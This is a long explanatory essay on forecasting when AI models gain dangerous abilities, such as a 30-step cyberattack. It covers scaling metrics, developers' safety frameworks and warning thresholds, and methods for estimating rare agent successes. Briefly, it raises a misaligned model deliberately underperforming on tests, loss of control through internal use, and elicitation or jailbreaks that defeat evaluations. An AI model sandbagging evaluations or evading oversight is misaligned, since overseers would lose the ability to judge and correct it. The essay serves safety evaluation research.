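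Among other things, the forecaster needs to know how the difficulty is spread over the steps. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time at 29 of the steps and 90% of the time at the remaining one. Its average error is about 4%, from which the formula gives a success rate of 30%. The true rate is 7.5%, because most attempts fail at the same step. If the next model fails at that step only 1% of the time, the success rate will rise to about 74%, while the average error will fall by only three percentage points. A forecaster who watched the average would first overestimate the danger and then be surprised by how fast it grew.

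The table has no dates, so forecasters need to estimate timing separately. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error on a benchmark takes roughly 90 times as much training computation under a widely used scaling law. But their framework also counts better algorithms and data as increases in effective computation, so the error can halve without a 90-fold increase in hardware or budget.

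Forecasters can also make these calculations only for tasks they have thought of. Wei observed that nobody knows the full range of abilities that have already emerged, because nobody has tested every possible task. This limits strict scores as much as smooth ones, since neither can reveal an ability that nobody tests. Xia "Ben" Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Quanta Magazine that larger models would inevitably borrow knowledge from other tasks and other models, and the magazine reported that new metrics would therefore probably not explain away emergence in them. Hu's comment is a conjecture about future models, and the article describes no experiment testing it.

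Evaluators who recorded only completed attacks would lose information they need. As with the arithmetic tests, a small number of attempts can hide large differences between low success rates. The models with error rates of 20% and 10% could easily both score zero, although the second is about 34 times as likely to complete the attack.

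## The case that smooth measures still give usable warning

Forecasters can sometimes predict when an ability will arrive even if it is harmless until complete. In a 2023 online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter wrote that people might be fine with an AI that could design up to 90% of a pathogen for a biological weapon, but "very dead at 100%". The commenter still hoped that researchers could find continuous measures that rise with the ability to finish the design, although such measures would probably be hard to devise.

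Another participant compared two predictions in which language models suddenly become competent hackers. In the first, this happens when developers use 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train them. In the second, it happens at an amount of computation that nobody can determine beforehand. Both predictions worried the participant, but the second did so much more. A developer has to arrange the money, chips and electricity for a large training run long before it starts, so a known threshold would leave time to tighten security first.

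### Adding dates to the thirty-step attack

The 30-step attack shows how much warning a smooth measure could give. Suppose a model currently fails at 20% of the steps and this error rate halves every four months, a pace chosen only for illustration. A forecaster who tracks the error rate can calculate today that the model's chance of completing the whole attack, now about one in 800, will reach about 47% in twelve months.

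A colleague who runs only ten full attempts at each test has a 1% chance of seeing any success today. In four months, when the error is 10%, the chance is about 35%. In eight months, it is 91%. If the colleague tests every four months, the first success will most likely appear in the eighth month, which leaves four months to prepare instead of twelve.

Evaluators need to design the test to measure the per-step error rate. If they stop each attempt at the first mistake, ten attempts yield only about 50 scored steps, mostly from the beginning of the attack. If they correct each mistake and let the model continue, they get 300. A model that fails at 60 of those 300 steps probably has a true error rate between 15% and 25%. If that rate halves exactly every four months, the model's success rate a year later would be between 39% and 56%.

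The halving time is harder to pin down. Suppose that the forecaster measured an error of 40% four months ago and 20% now, on 300 steps each time. The best estimate is a halving time of four months, but chance variation in the two tests is compatible with anything from about three months to six and a half. The number of steps in a real attack is also uncertain. For an attack with n steps, a current error of ε₀ and a halving time of h months, the time until the model succeeds half the time is

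months = h × log₂(ε₀ / ε₅₀), where ε₅₀ = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

With a current error of 20%, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Steps in the attack | Error halves every 3 months | Error halves every 4 months | Error halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 30 | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 60 | 12 months | 16 months | 25 months |

Doubling the number of steps adds only about one halving time, so a forecaster can be wrong about the length of an attack and still get a useful date, but an error in the halving time lengthens or shortens the whole forecast. When both are uncertain, the success rate twelve months from now ranges from 5% for the longest attack and slowest progress in the table to 83% for the shortest attack and fastest progress. The forecaster can justify preparing for the attack but should not promise a date.

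### What the forecast depends on

Such a forecast is useful only if the trend is stable, the forecaster knows how the proxy relates to task success, someone knows what success rate is dangerous, and the lead time is longer than the time needed to respond.

Trends can stall or speed up. If the error in the example stayed at 5%, the success rate would stay at 21%. If a new training method suddenly halved the error, every later date would come four months sooner. One participant in the 2023 discussion added that S-shaped curves are extremely hard to predict before they begin to level off, because many curves fit the early part.

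The link between proxy and success in the formula for the 30-step attack is an assumption. Real proxies come with no such formula, and a link that seems to hold can break. A sceptic in the same discussion recalled benchmarks that had stopped tracking the task of interest at unexpected times. When asked for examples, they mentioned Go ratings and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which they remembered as having almost no precursor. They cited both from memory and gave no data.

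The threshold also needs a definition. The table uses a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can make two dozen attempts might be satisfied with 4%, which the model in the example reaches after only four months. Developers have struggled to define thresholds in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, acknowledged that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

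Response times vary, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* documents one. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of building a better internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report such weaknesses, and it focused on the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it started, and it finished on 6 October, seven and a half months later. A project of that length fits within the twelve months of notice in the example, but not within the four months that the colleague who counts only complete attacks would probably get.

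### The approximate continuity assumption

Google DeepMind bases part of its safety strategy on the assumption that general AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this the approximate continuity assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. If it holds, developers can extrapolate trends and prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale. For example, they can improve misuse detection before models become dangerous hackers, and strengthen the isolated environments that models run in before models can copy themselves out.

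Shah and colleagues do not require perfect predictability. They consider a sudden improvement tolerable under three conditions:

- It is not too large: the model does not go from completely incapable to reliable in one jump.
- Such surprises are not too frequent, so developers can afford to deal with the few that occur.
- It is not too general: the jump affects a narrow ability, and weaknesses elsewhere still prevent the model from completing real tasks.

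The limit on size reflects their view that the main dangers involve complex plans, which a model can carry out only if it performs reliably. The 30-step attack partly supports this. A model that suddenly went from failing every step to getting each one right half the time would still complete the attack only about once in a billion attempts. But an attacker does not always need reliability. In the example, a model that succeeds 47% of the time is already dangerous if it can attack the same network twice.

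Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergent abilities to check how often large jumps in performance occur. On most tasks, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in training computation. Another was GPT-4 on a task from a competition to find unusual scaling trends, after an estimated tenfold increase. They argue that steps of this size between successive models are rare.

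This is encouraging evidence, but 90% is a demanding cutoff. If the error halves every four months, the model in the example would take about 21 months to go from 1% to 90% success, but only about 11 months to reach 50%. A search for leaps above 90% could therefore miss many of the leaps that matter to a defender. The tasks in this literature are also mostly harmless tests. A cyberattack is an individual task, so steady averages over many tasks provide limited reassurance.

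Like Wei, Shah and colleagues are unsure whether a smooth metric can predict the one people care about. They rely more on the steadiness of broad benchmarks and on the history of technology. In a study they cite, it took an extensive search to find several cases of a technology advancing by more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once, which suggests that such jumps are rare.

Two of their caveats concern lead time. Many academic studies vary model size but keep the surrounding software the same, so they can miss jumps that come from better elicitation. If outsiders discovered a technique that made models already on the market much more capable, users would gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

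The other caveat is that the assumption relates progress to inputs rather than calendar time, and places no limit on how fast those inputs grow. If AI systems began to automate AI research, abilities could improve greatly in a short time while still rising smoothly with research effort. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems would then also have to do much of the safety work, so preparation could speed up too. That might help a laboratory, but hospitals and power companies would still need time to install fixes.

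### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

Most large developers have published rules that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers. Most of these policies describe levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and use evaluations to check whether a model has reached them. To give warning in time, the evaluations have to flag a model before it reaches those levels.

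When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps this design. It defines Critical Capability Levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route, and sets lower alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and prepares a response. This version also adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability.

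Google DeepMind calls the margin a safety buffer and may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. The 30-step attack shows why it might have to. Suppose the danger begins at a 50% success rate and the company tests every four months. If the error rate per step also halves every four months, an alert threshold at 25% success gives one full testing interval of warning. If the error rate starts halving every two months, the threshold has to drop to about 6% to give the same warning. A fixed threshold would give less warning as progress sped up, and the company could correct it only by measuring the trend in the error rate.

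The framework offers less assurance that there will be enough time to respond. Google DeepMind says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the dangerous level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. Some of the warning time may therefore pass before work on the final safeguards begins.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 set a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the tested model and a dangerous one. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms double its effect every eight months. At those rates, effective computation grows sixfold in about nine months. But in an October 2024 review that Anthropic (2026) includes in its record of policy changes, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer.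 It could not predict the margin confidently with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that it might need quantitative predictions later.

That review openly relies on smoothness to make up for a margin that nobody could measure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis.

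The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a trend in one of its thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic compares this rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Applying this rule could reveal acceleration that would make older forecasts too slow. The policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. These would add a margin below this one.

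Anthropic publishes its general risk reports every three to six months. In the 30-step example, the success rate could rise from 4% to 34% in six months, so a fixed schedule could miss most of the change. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for certain risks. It also requires one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

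A developer can also respond to a short lead time by slowing down. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from stricter industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone, though it remained free to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back a release gives defenders more time before the public can misuse that model, but it does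 not stop other developers or remove risks from the company's internal use of the model.

### When the precursor arrives with the danger

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that such margins are not dependable. They say the margins assume that measurable precursor abilities exist and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous ability emerges, and they consider both assumptions poorly supported.

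The gap between the precursor and the danger might be smaller than expected, and a model could cross it between two tests. The dangerous ability might also appear without the expected precursor, or at the same time as it if a third factor causes both. Barnett and Thiergart mention improved elicitation as one possible cause. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, evaluators first found that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit only 5% of one type of flaw. With new software built around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size would have had no reason to expect this improvement, because the model had not changed.

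If a model's error rate falls gradually, its success on a short task can give warning of success on a longer one, because both depend on that rate. Suppose that breaking into a single machine takes five steps and the complete attack takes 30, with the same error rate on every step. If the error rate halves every four months, the model will succeed at the break-in half the time about ten months before it does so at the full attack. But if a new set of tools cuts the error rate from 20% to 2% at once, success rises from 33% to 90% on the break-in and from about 0.1% to 55% on the full attack, and evaluators would discover both increases on the same day.

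The objection therefore depends on how often the common cause changes abruptly between tests. Shah and colleagues' finding that general abilities rarely jump makes a simultaneous jump less likely, but their evidence is about model size and is less informative about improvements in elicitation. More frequent testing would catch a narrow gap but wouldn't help with a simultaneous jump. Google DeepMind tries to reduce the danger from elicitation by testing models with the kinds of tools and extra computation that people are likely to use with them, which works for improvements that evaluators can anticipate.

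Evaluators can also choose precursors that the dangerous task requires. If every possible attack on a network begins with gaining access, a model that cannot gain access cannot complete any of them. A model cannot become dangerous before it has such a precursor, although it can gain both abilities at the same time. But it is hard to know whether a step is really necessary, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may find approaches in the real world that evaluators never tested.

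They do accept that evaluators could catch a sudden ability before the public gains access to it. If thorough tests show that a finished model can help people carry out attacks, the developer can add safeguards or decide not to release it. Testing can therefore protect against misuse even if forecasting fails, but only if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities and the developer keeps the model from being stolen.

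Testing a finished model offers less protection if the danger comes from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on tests. Developers facing this risk would need a warning before they finished training, when they could observe only earlier versions and weaker models.

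## Can smooth measures on weaker models predict task success in stronger ones?

Forecasters can predict the loss of a model that has not been trained yet with some confidence. Converting that loss into a success rate is harder, and how hard depends on whether any existing model can do the task. Once models score above chance, forecasters can extrapolate the trend in their scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If every existing model still scores at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, and this is the stage when forecasters of dangerous abilities most need warning.

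### Pooling models from many developers

Early attempts related benchmark scores directly to training computation. Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of public models from several developers. One weakness of this approach is that some developers get much more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces computation with a measure of general ability. It uses the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. One underlying dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main dimension rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

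To predict accuracy on a new task, they fitted the formula

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) ≈ a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on the three dimensions. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If equal steps in general ability each add 1.5 to it, accuracy might go from 1% to 4%, 17%, 48% and 80%. The rise looks sudden, but the two weakest models contain enough information to predict it.

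The weaker models' success rates must be measured precisely, though. A model with a true success rate of 4.3% will score 3% or lower (six or fewer correct answers) on about a quarter of 200-question tests. If a forecaster took its rate to be 3%, the formula would predict 47% for the strongest model instead of 80%, even if the 1% figure for the weakest model were exact.

Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted it to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones. The usual cutoff between the two groups was Meta's Llama 2 7B. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on training computation. For the two arithmetic tasks, the usual cutoff left too many nearly perfect models in the weaker group, so the team lowered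 it to a quarter of the computation. This made the test harder, but a real forecaster wouldn't know where the transition lay, and so couldn't choose a cutoff this way.

The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024, and they still held when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. This was a real forecast about new models, but stronger models in the original data had already shown the abilities in question, so it did not test whether the method could predict an ability that no model yet had.

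The results for agents, models that take actions over many steps, are closer to what a safety forecaster needs. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on two collections of agent tasks from models that scored more than 10% lower. Programming ability was especially important to the prediction. But the test involved only three held-out results, each an average over many tasks, which can hide a large error on any one task.

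### Fine-tuning to find a threshold early

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case, in which every available model performs at about chance. It uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished or partly finished model further on examples of a task. The study found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in a prompt. The more fine-tuning examples a model gets, the weaker it can be and still show the ability.

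They first modelled accuracy as a flat line followed by a slope:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss (its loss on the general text it learned from), B is the score at chance level, A is the slope and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They then fitted a second formula for the way E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

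The constants k, α and C come from fine-tuning weak models on many different amounts of data. Setting D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a future model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the stronger saved versions to see how early the forecast would have worked.

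| Benchmark | What it tests | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

At the growth rates cited earlier, a factor of 4.3 gives about seven months' notice and a factor of 1.9 gives about three. The forecaster would spend some of that time fine-tuning.

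The forecasts are also less precise than they look. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times as much computation. A forecast could therefore count as successful while misjudging the required computation by a factor comparable to how far ahead it was made. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

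Their most ambitious forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that models of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 to test this on.

Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task done correctly, which is a further obstacle for dangerous tasks. Snell and colleagues often got the most useful results from a few hundred examples. Evaluators could assemble a few hundred short exploits more easily than a few hundred complete attacks on company networks. Snell and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

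### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

On some tasks, smooth metrics don't show progress before the threshold, so the mirage argument doesn't make fine-tuning unnecessary. An early example was Wei's phonetic transcription task, where the loss itself had a kink.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested versions saved during training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size, which supports using loss in forecasting.

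On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. When the team replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer on the two multiple-choice exams, that probability also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2. Snell and colleagues found similar thresholds with a probability-based metric on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

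The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explained why this doesn't vindicate the smooth metric. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A will be right a quarter of the time and average 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% will score 0.75, although it knows no more about the questions. The early improvement could therefore come from a model becoming less confident in its guesses. A forecaster who extrapolated it would be following a trend that had little to do with answering exam questions.

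The finding that four quite different benchmarks shared a threshold is still useful. A developer who knew the loss at which a dangerous ability appeared could use scaling laws to estimate how large a model had to be to reach it. But Du and colleagues discovered the threshold by training models past it, and they do not claim that further thresholds exist at lower losses. The value of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they divided it into tokens, so another developer could not simply adopt it.

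In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They describe one hypothesis for why the overall loss is still smooth. A model may learn many small skills, each abruptly, but at different times because the training text requires some much more often than others.

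### The probability of the wrong answers

A model can also become better at giving the right answer and still lose marks. Schaeffer and colleagues investigated this in their 2024 paper on why downstream abilities remained hard to predict. They calculated how closely the score on each question, rather than the benchmark average, followed training computation across a family of models. Predictability depended heavily on whether they measured the probability a model gives to the correct option out of its whole vocabulary or only out of the listed choices.

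Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. The models below differ only in size, and the remaining probability goes to words outside the options.

| Model | Probability of B | Probability of C | Probability of A and D together | B's share of the listed options | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 4% | 5% | 53% | 1 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 10% | 38% | 0 |
| Large | 60% | 25% | 5% | 67% | 1 |

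The log-likelihood of B rises at every step, but the grade goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model has learned that the answer should be one of the listed letters, but it has moved more probability to C than to B. To predict its grade, a forecaster would have to know how the probabilities of both B and C change with size, and a scaling law for the correct answer contains no information about C.

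This problem is most severe for multiple-choice tests. It does not arise when a model samples a written answer, but it does if the software always picks the most probable token, because the output then depends on how each token's probability compares with those of specific alternatives. A forecaster therefore needs to know how people will run the model as well as what its loss will be.

### The same training recipe with different results

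All of these methods assume that training the same model twice would produce about the same abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small models hundreds of times. They kept the data and settings the same and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data.

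In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size, with different random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. The smallest models all failed. At two attention heads per layer in one series, or three layers in another, the models suddenly split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens.) At larger sizes, more of the models were in the successful group. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds.

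To check whether strict marking had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and still found two groups. They also found two groups in an experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They made 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter version, replaced the last layers of each with random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, some copies scored near zero on MMLU and the others scored 25% or more. The groups were also visible in the log-likelihood of the answers, but the overall training loss was nearly the same in every run and formed a single cluster.

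A forecaster looking at the training loss would not have known which runs had learned the task. Average accuracy can also mislead. If 60% of runs get everything right and 40% get everything wrong, the average is 60%, but no single run has that accuracy. A developer who can afford only one large run needs to estimate the chance that it will succeed.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest a way to gain lead time. Some runs succeeded at smaller model sizes than the one at which most did, so a forecaster who trained many small models might see an early success. If 5% of runs learn the ability, the forecaster would need 14 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one success and 59 for a 95% chance. That many runs is practical for toy models but expensive for anything larger.

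It is unclear how often large models split in this way. The copies of Qwen that failed were mostly unable to answer in the required format, a much simpler skill than passing the exam. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of complete training runs in which most abilities appeared at similar stages regardless of the seed, although a few runs differed substantially. Variation between seeds is therefore a good reason to widen a forecast's margin of error, but there is little evidence that chance determines the abilities of large models.

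### Watching for a precursor inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for parts of a mechanism that form before the ability the mechanism supports. Most evidence for this comes from hindsight. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually analyse the finished mechanism, work out what preceded it, and then find it in saved versions of the same model. Barez and colleagues consider forecasting underdeveloped for the abilities that matter to safety.

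In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) made such forecasts for a simple ability called induction. A model that has seen the sequence A B C earlier in a text and now sees A B can use induction to predict C. In a transformer, this takes two attention heads in different layers. One, the previous-token head, marks each token with the token that came before it. The other uses these marks to find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed. Because the second head depends on the first, the previous-token head is a natural precursor of induction.

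Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Howe counted induction as present when repetition raised the log-likelihood of the right token by at least 2 units, which is about a sevenfold increase in its probability. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention reached 0.10.

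The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time. Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss and gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the best threshold afterwards. That alarm had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it was detecting induction as the models acquired it. This is evidence that two measures can be equally well correlated with an ability but differ greatly in how much warning they give.

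Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window of 300 steps, and induction appeared within that window in all 15 of the other runs. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new models. The window was correct for all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and for 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

### The trap language

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm in the original language. Previous-token attention helped only with induction in that language, so models trained on data without repetition would have gained nothing from developing it.

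Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition, so previous-token attention was useful even without induction. The alarm went off in all 10 models that could not acquire induction, in some cases after only 650 steps. Previous-token attention was still necessary for induction, but it was no longer evidence that induction would follow.

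Howe fixed the alarm by also requiring a slight improvement on repeated text at the same time. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in the 10 blocked models. In 10 models that did acquire induction, it perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Zero false alarms in 10 runs is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. In the original experiment, the slight improvement on repeated text did not by itself correlate with when induction arrived.

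The 975-step lead did not hold under all settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the lead 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm went off after a median of 84% of the time induction took to appear, so Howe replaced the fixed lead with a proportional one, predicting that induction would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. The new rule was correct for all five runs in another test with a new learning rate.

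The proportional rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts induction between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. In the original 30 runs, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who knew when induction appeared in earlier runs with the same settings could have made a forecast nearly as narrow without looking inside the model. The alarm is more useful when the settings are new.

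Howe says these results don't establish that the method works for the largest models. They cover one ability with a well-understood mechanism, in networks small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Nobody knows what internal structure precedes the ability to plan a cyberattack. Developers also rarely have dozens of identical runs to calibrate an alarm, or versions of a large model that cannot acquire the ability. However, saved versions of public models show that the precursor of induction also comes first in larger networks. In OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor was present after a billion tokens of training, when induction was still absent.

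The lead time is also short for defenders. If a training run reached a dangerous ability on day 60 and the alarm went off 84% of the way there, the developer would have between nine and ten days' notice. That is enough time to stop the run and tighten security around the model, but not enough for hospitals to repair their software.

### Models that learn to reason

The studies by Ruan et al., Snell et al. and Du et al. mostly concern models trained to predict text. Developers now train their leading models further with reinforcement learning. They let a model attempt problems, often after writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. This further training weakens the link between log-likelihood and success in several ways.

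Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning begins. Two models trained from the same starting point, one with a little reinforcement learning and one with a lot, would have the same pretraining loss. Du and colleagues did not examine different training algorithms, and Snell and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to models trained differently. A loss threshold such as 2.2 therefore may not hold for models trained in other ways.

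Measuring the log-likelihood of the correct answer directly after the question doesn't solve the problem, because a reasoning model does not answer there. Its chance of success is

success rate = sum over all possible reasoning texts of (probability of the reasoning × probability of a correct answer after it)

No one can sum the probabilities of every possible text. An evaluator could instead measure the log-likelihood of one reference solution, but this may fall even as the model's success rate rises. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of following the reference solution, a 10% chance of finding another correct one and an 80% chance of failing. After reinforcement learning, it follows the reference only 2% of the time but finds another correct solution 88% of the time. Its success rate has risen from 20% to 90%, while the log-likelihood of the reference solution has fallen from −2.3 to −3.9.

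The evaluator could also let the model write its own reasoning and then measure the probability of the correct answer. The reasoning has often settled on an answer by then, so this probability will usually be close to 0 or 1, and its average over many attempts will be almost the same as the success rate. For these models, the success rate over many attempts is therefore a better basis for a forecast than the log-likelihood of a fixed text. The success rate varies gradually as long as the model succeeds occasionally, but it shows no trend when every attempt fails.

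Ruan and colleagues' approach is easier to adapt because it requires only test scores. They also fitted curves to models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and predicted fairly accurately how much stronger models would gain from reasoning step by step on GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test. This is evidence against Wei's view that such gains could not be foreseen from small models, at least for this test. But those models reasoned because a prompt contained worked examples, and reinforcement learning may improve mathematics and programming much more than other abilities. A forecaster would need to refit the curves to models trained with reinforcement learning and check them on later ones.

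Log-likelihood can still help predict a model's performance before reinforcement learning, but it is risky to treat that as a prediction of the finished model's performance. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was often enough to bring out an ability in a model that otherwise performed at chance. If reinforcement learning has a similar effect, forecasts of when an ability will arrive will be too late if they are based on prompting untuned models.

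## Graded measures for agents that either succeed or fail

An agent that breaks into a network might issue hundreds of commands and read the output after each one. As with reasoning models, the log-likelihood of one reference solution predicts the agent's chances of success poorly, so evaluators have to build smooth measures from runs that each end in success or failure.

The simplest such measure is the success rate, which is hard to estimate when successes are rare. If an agent fails all n of its runs, the highest true success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

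upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. If an agent succeeds 0.1% of the time, evaluators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. At an hour per run, that is 125 days of computer time. As with the small arithmetic tests, evaluators who do only ten runs can easily miss a large improvement.

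### Multiplying milestones

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to observe. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested both.

The first method divides a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and measure how often it passes the next. They then multiply the results:

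success rate = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first. Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of 0.1%. With 100 runs per milestone, evaluators will see about ten successes at each. These 300 partial runs estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 3,400 complete ones.

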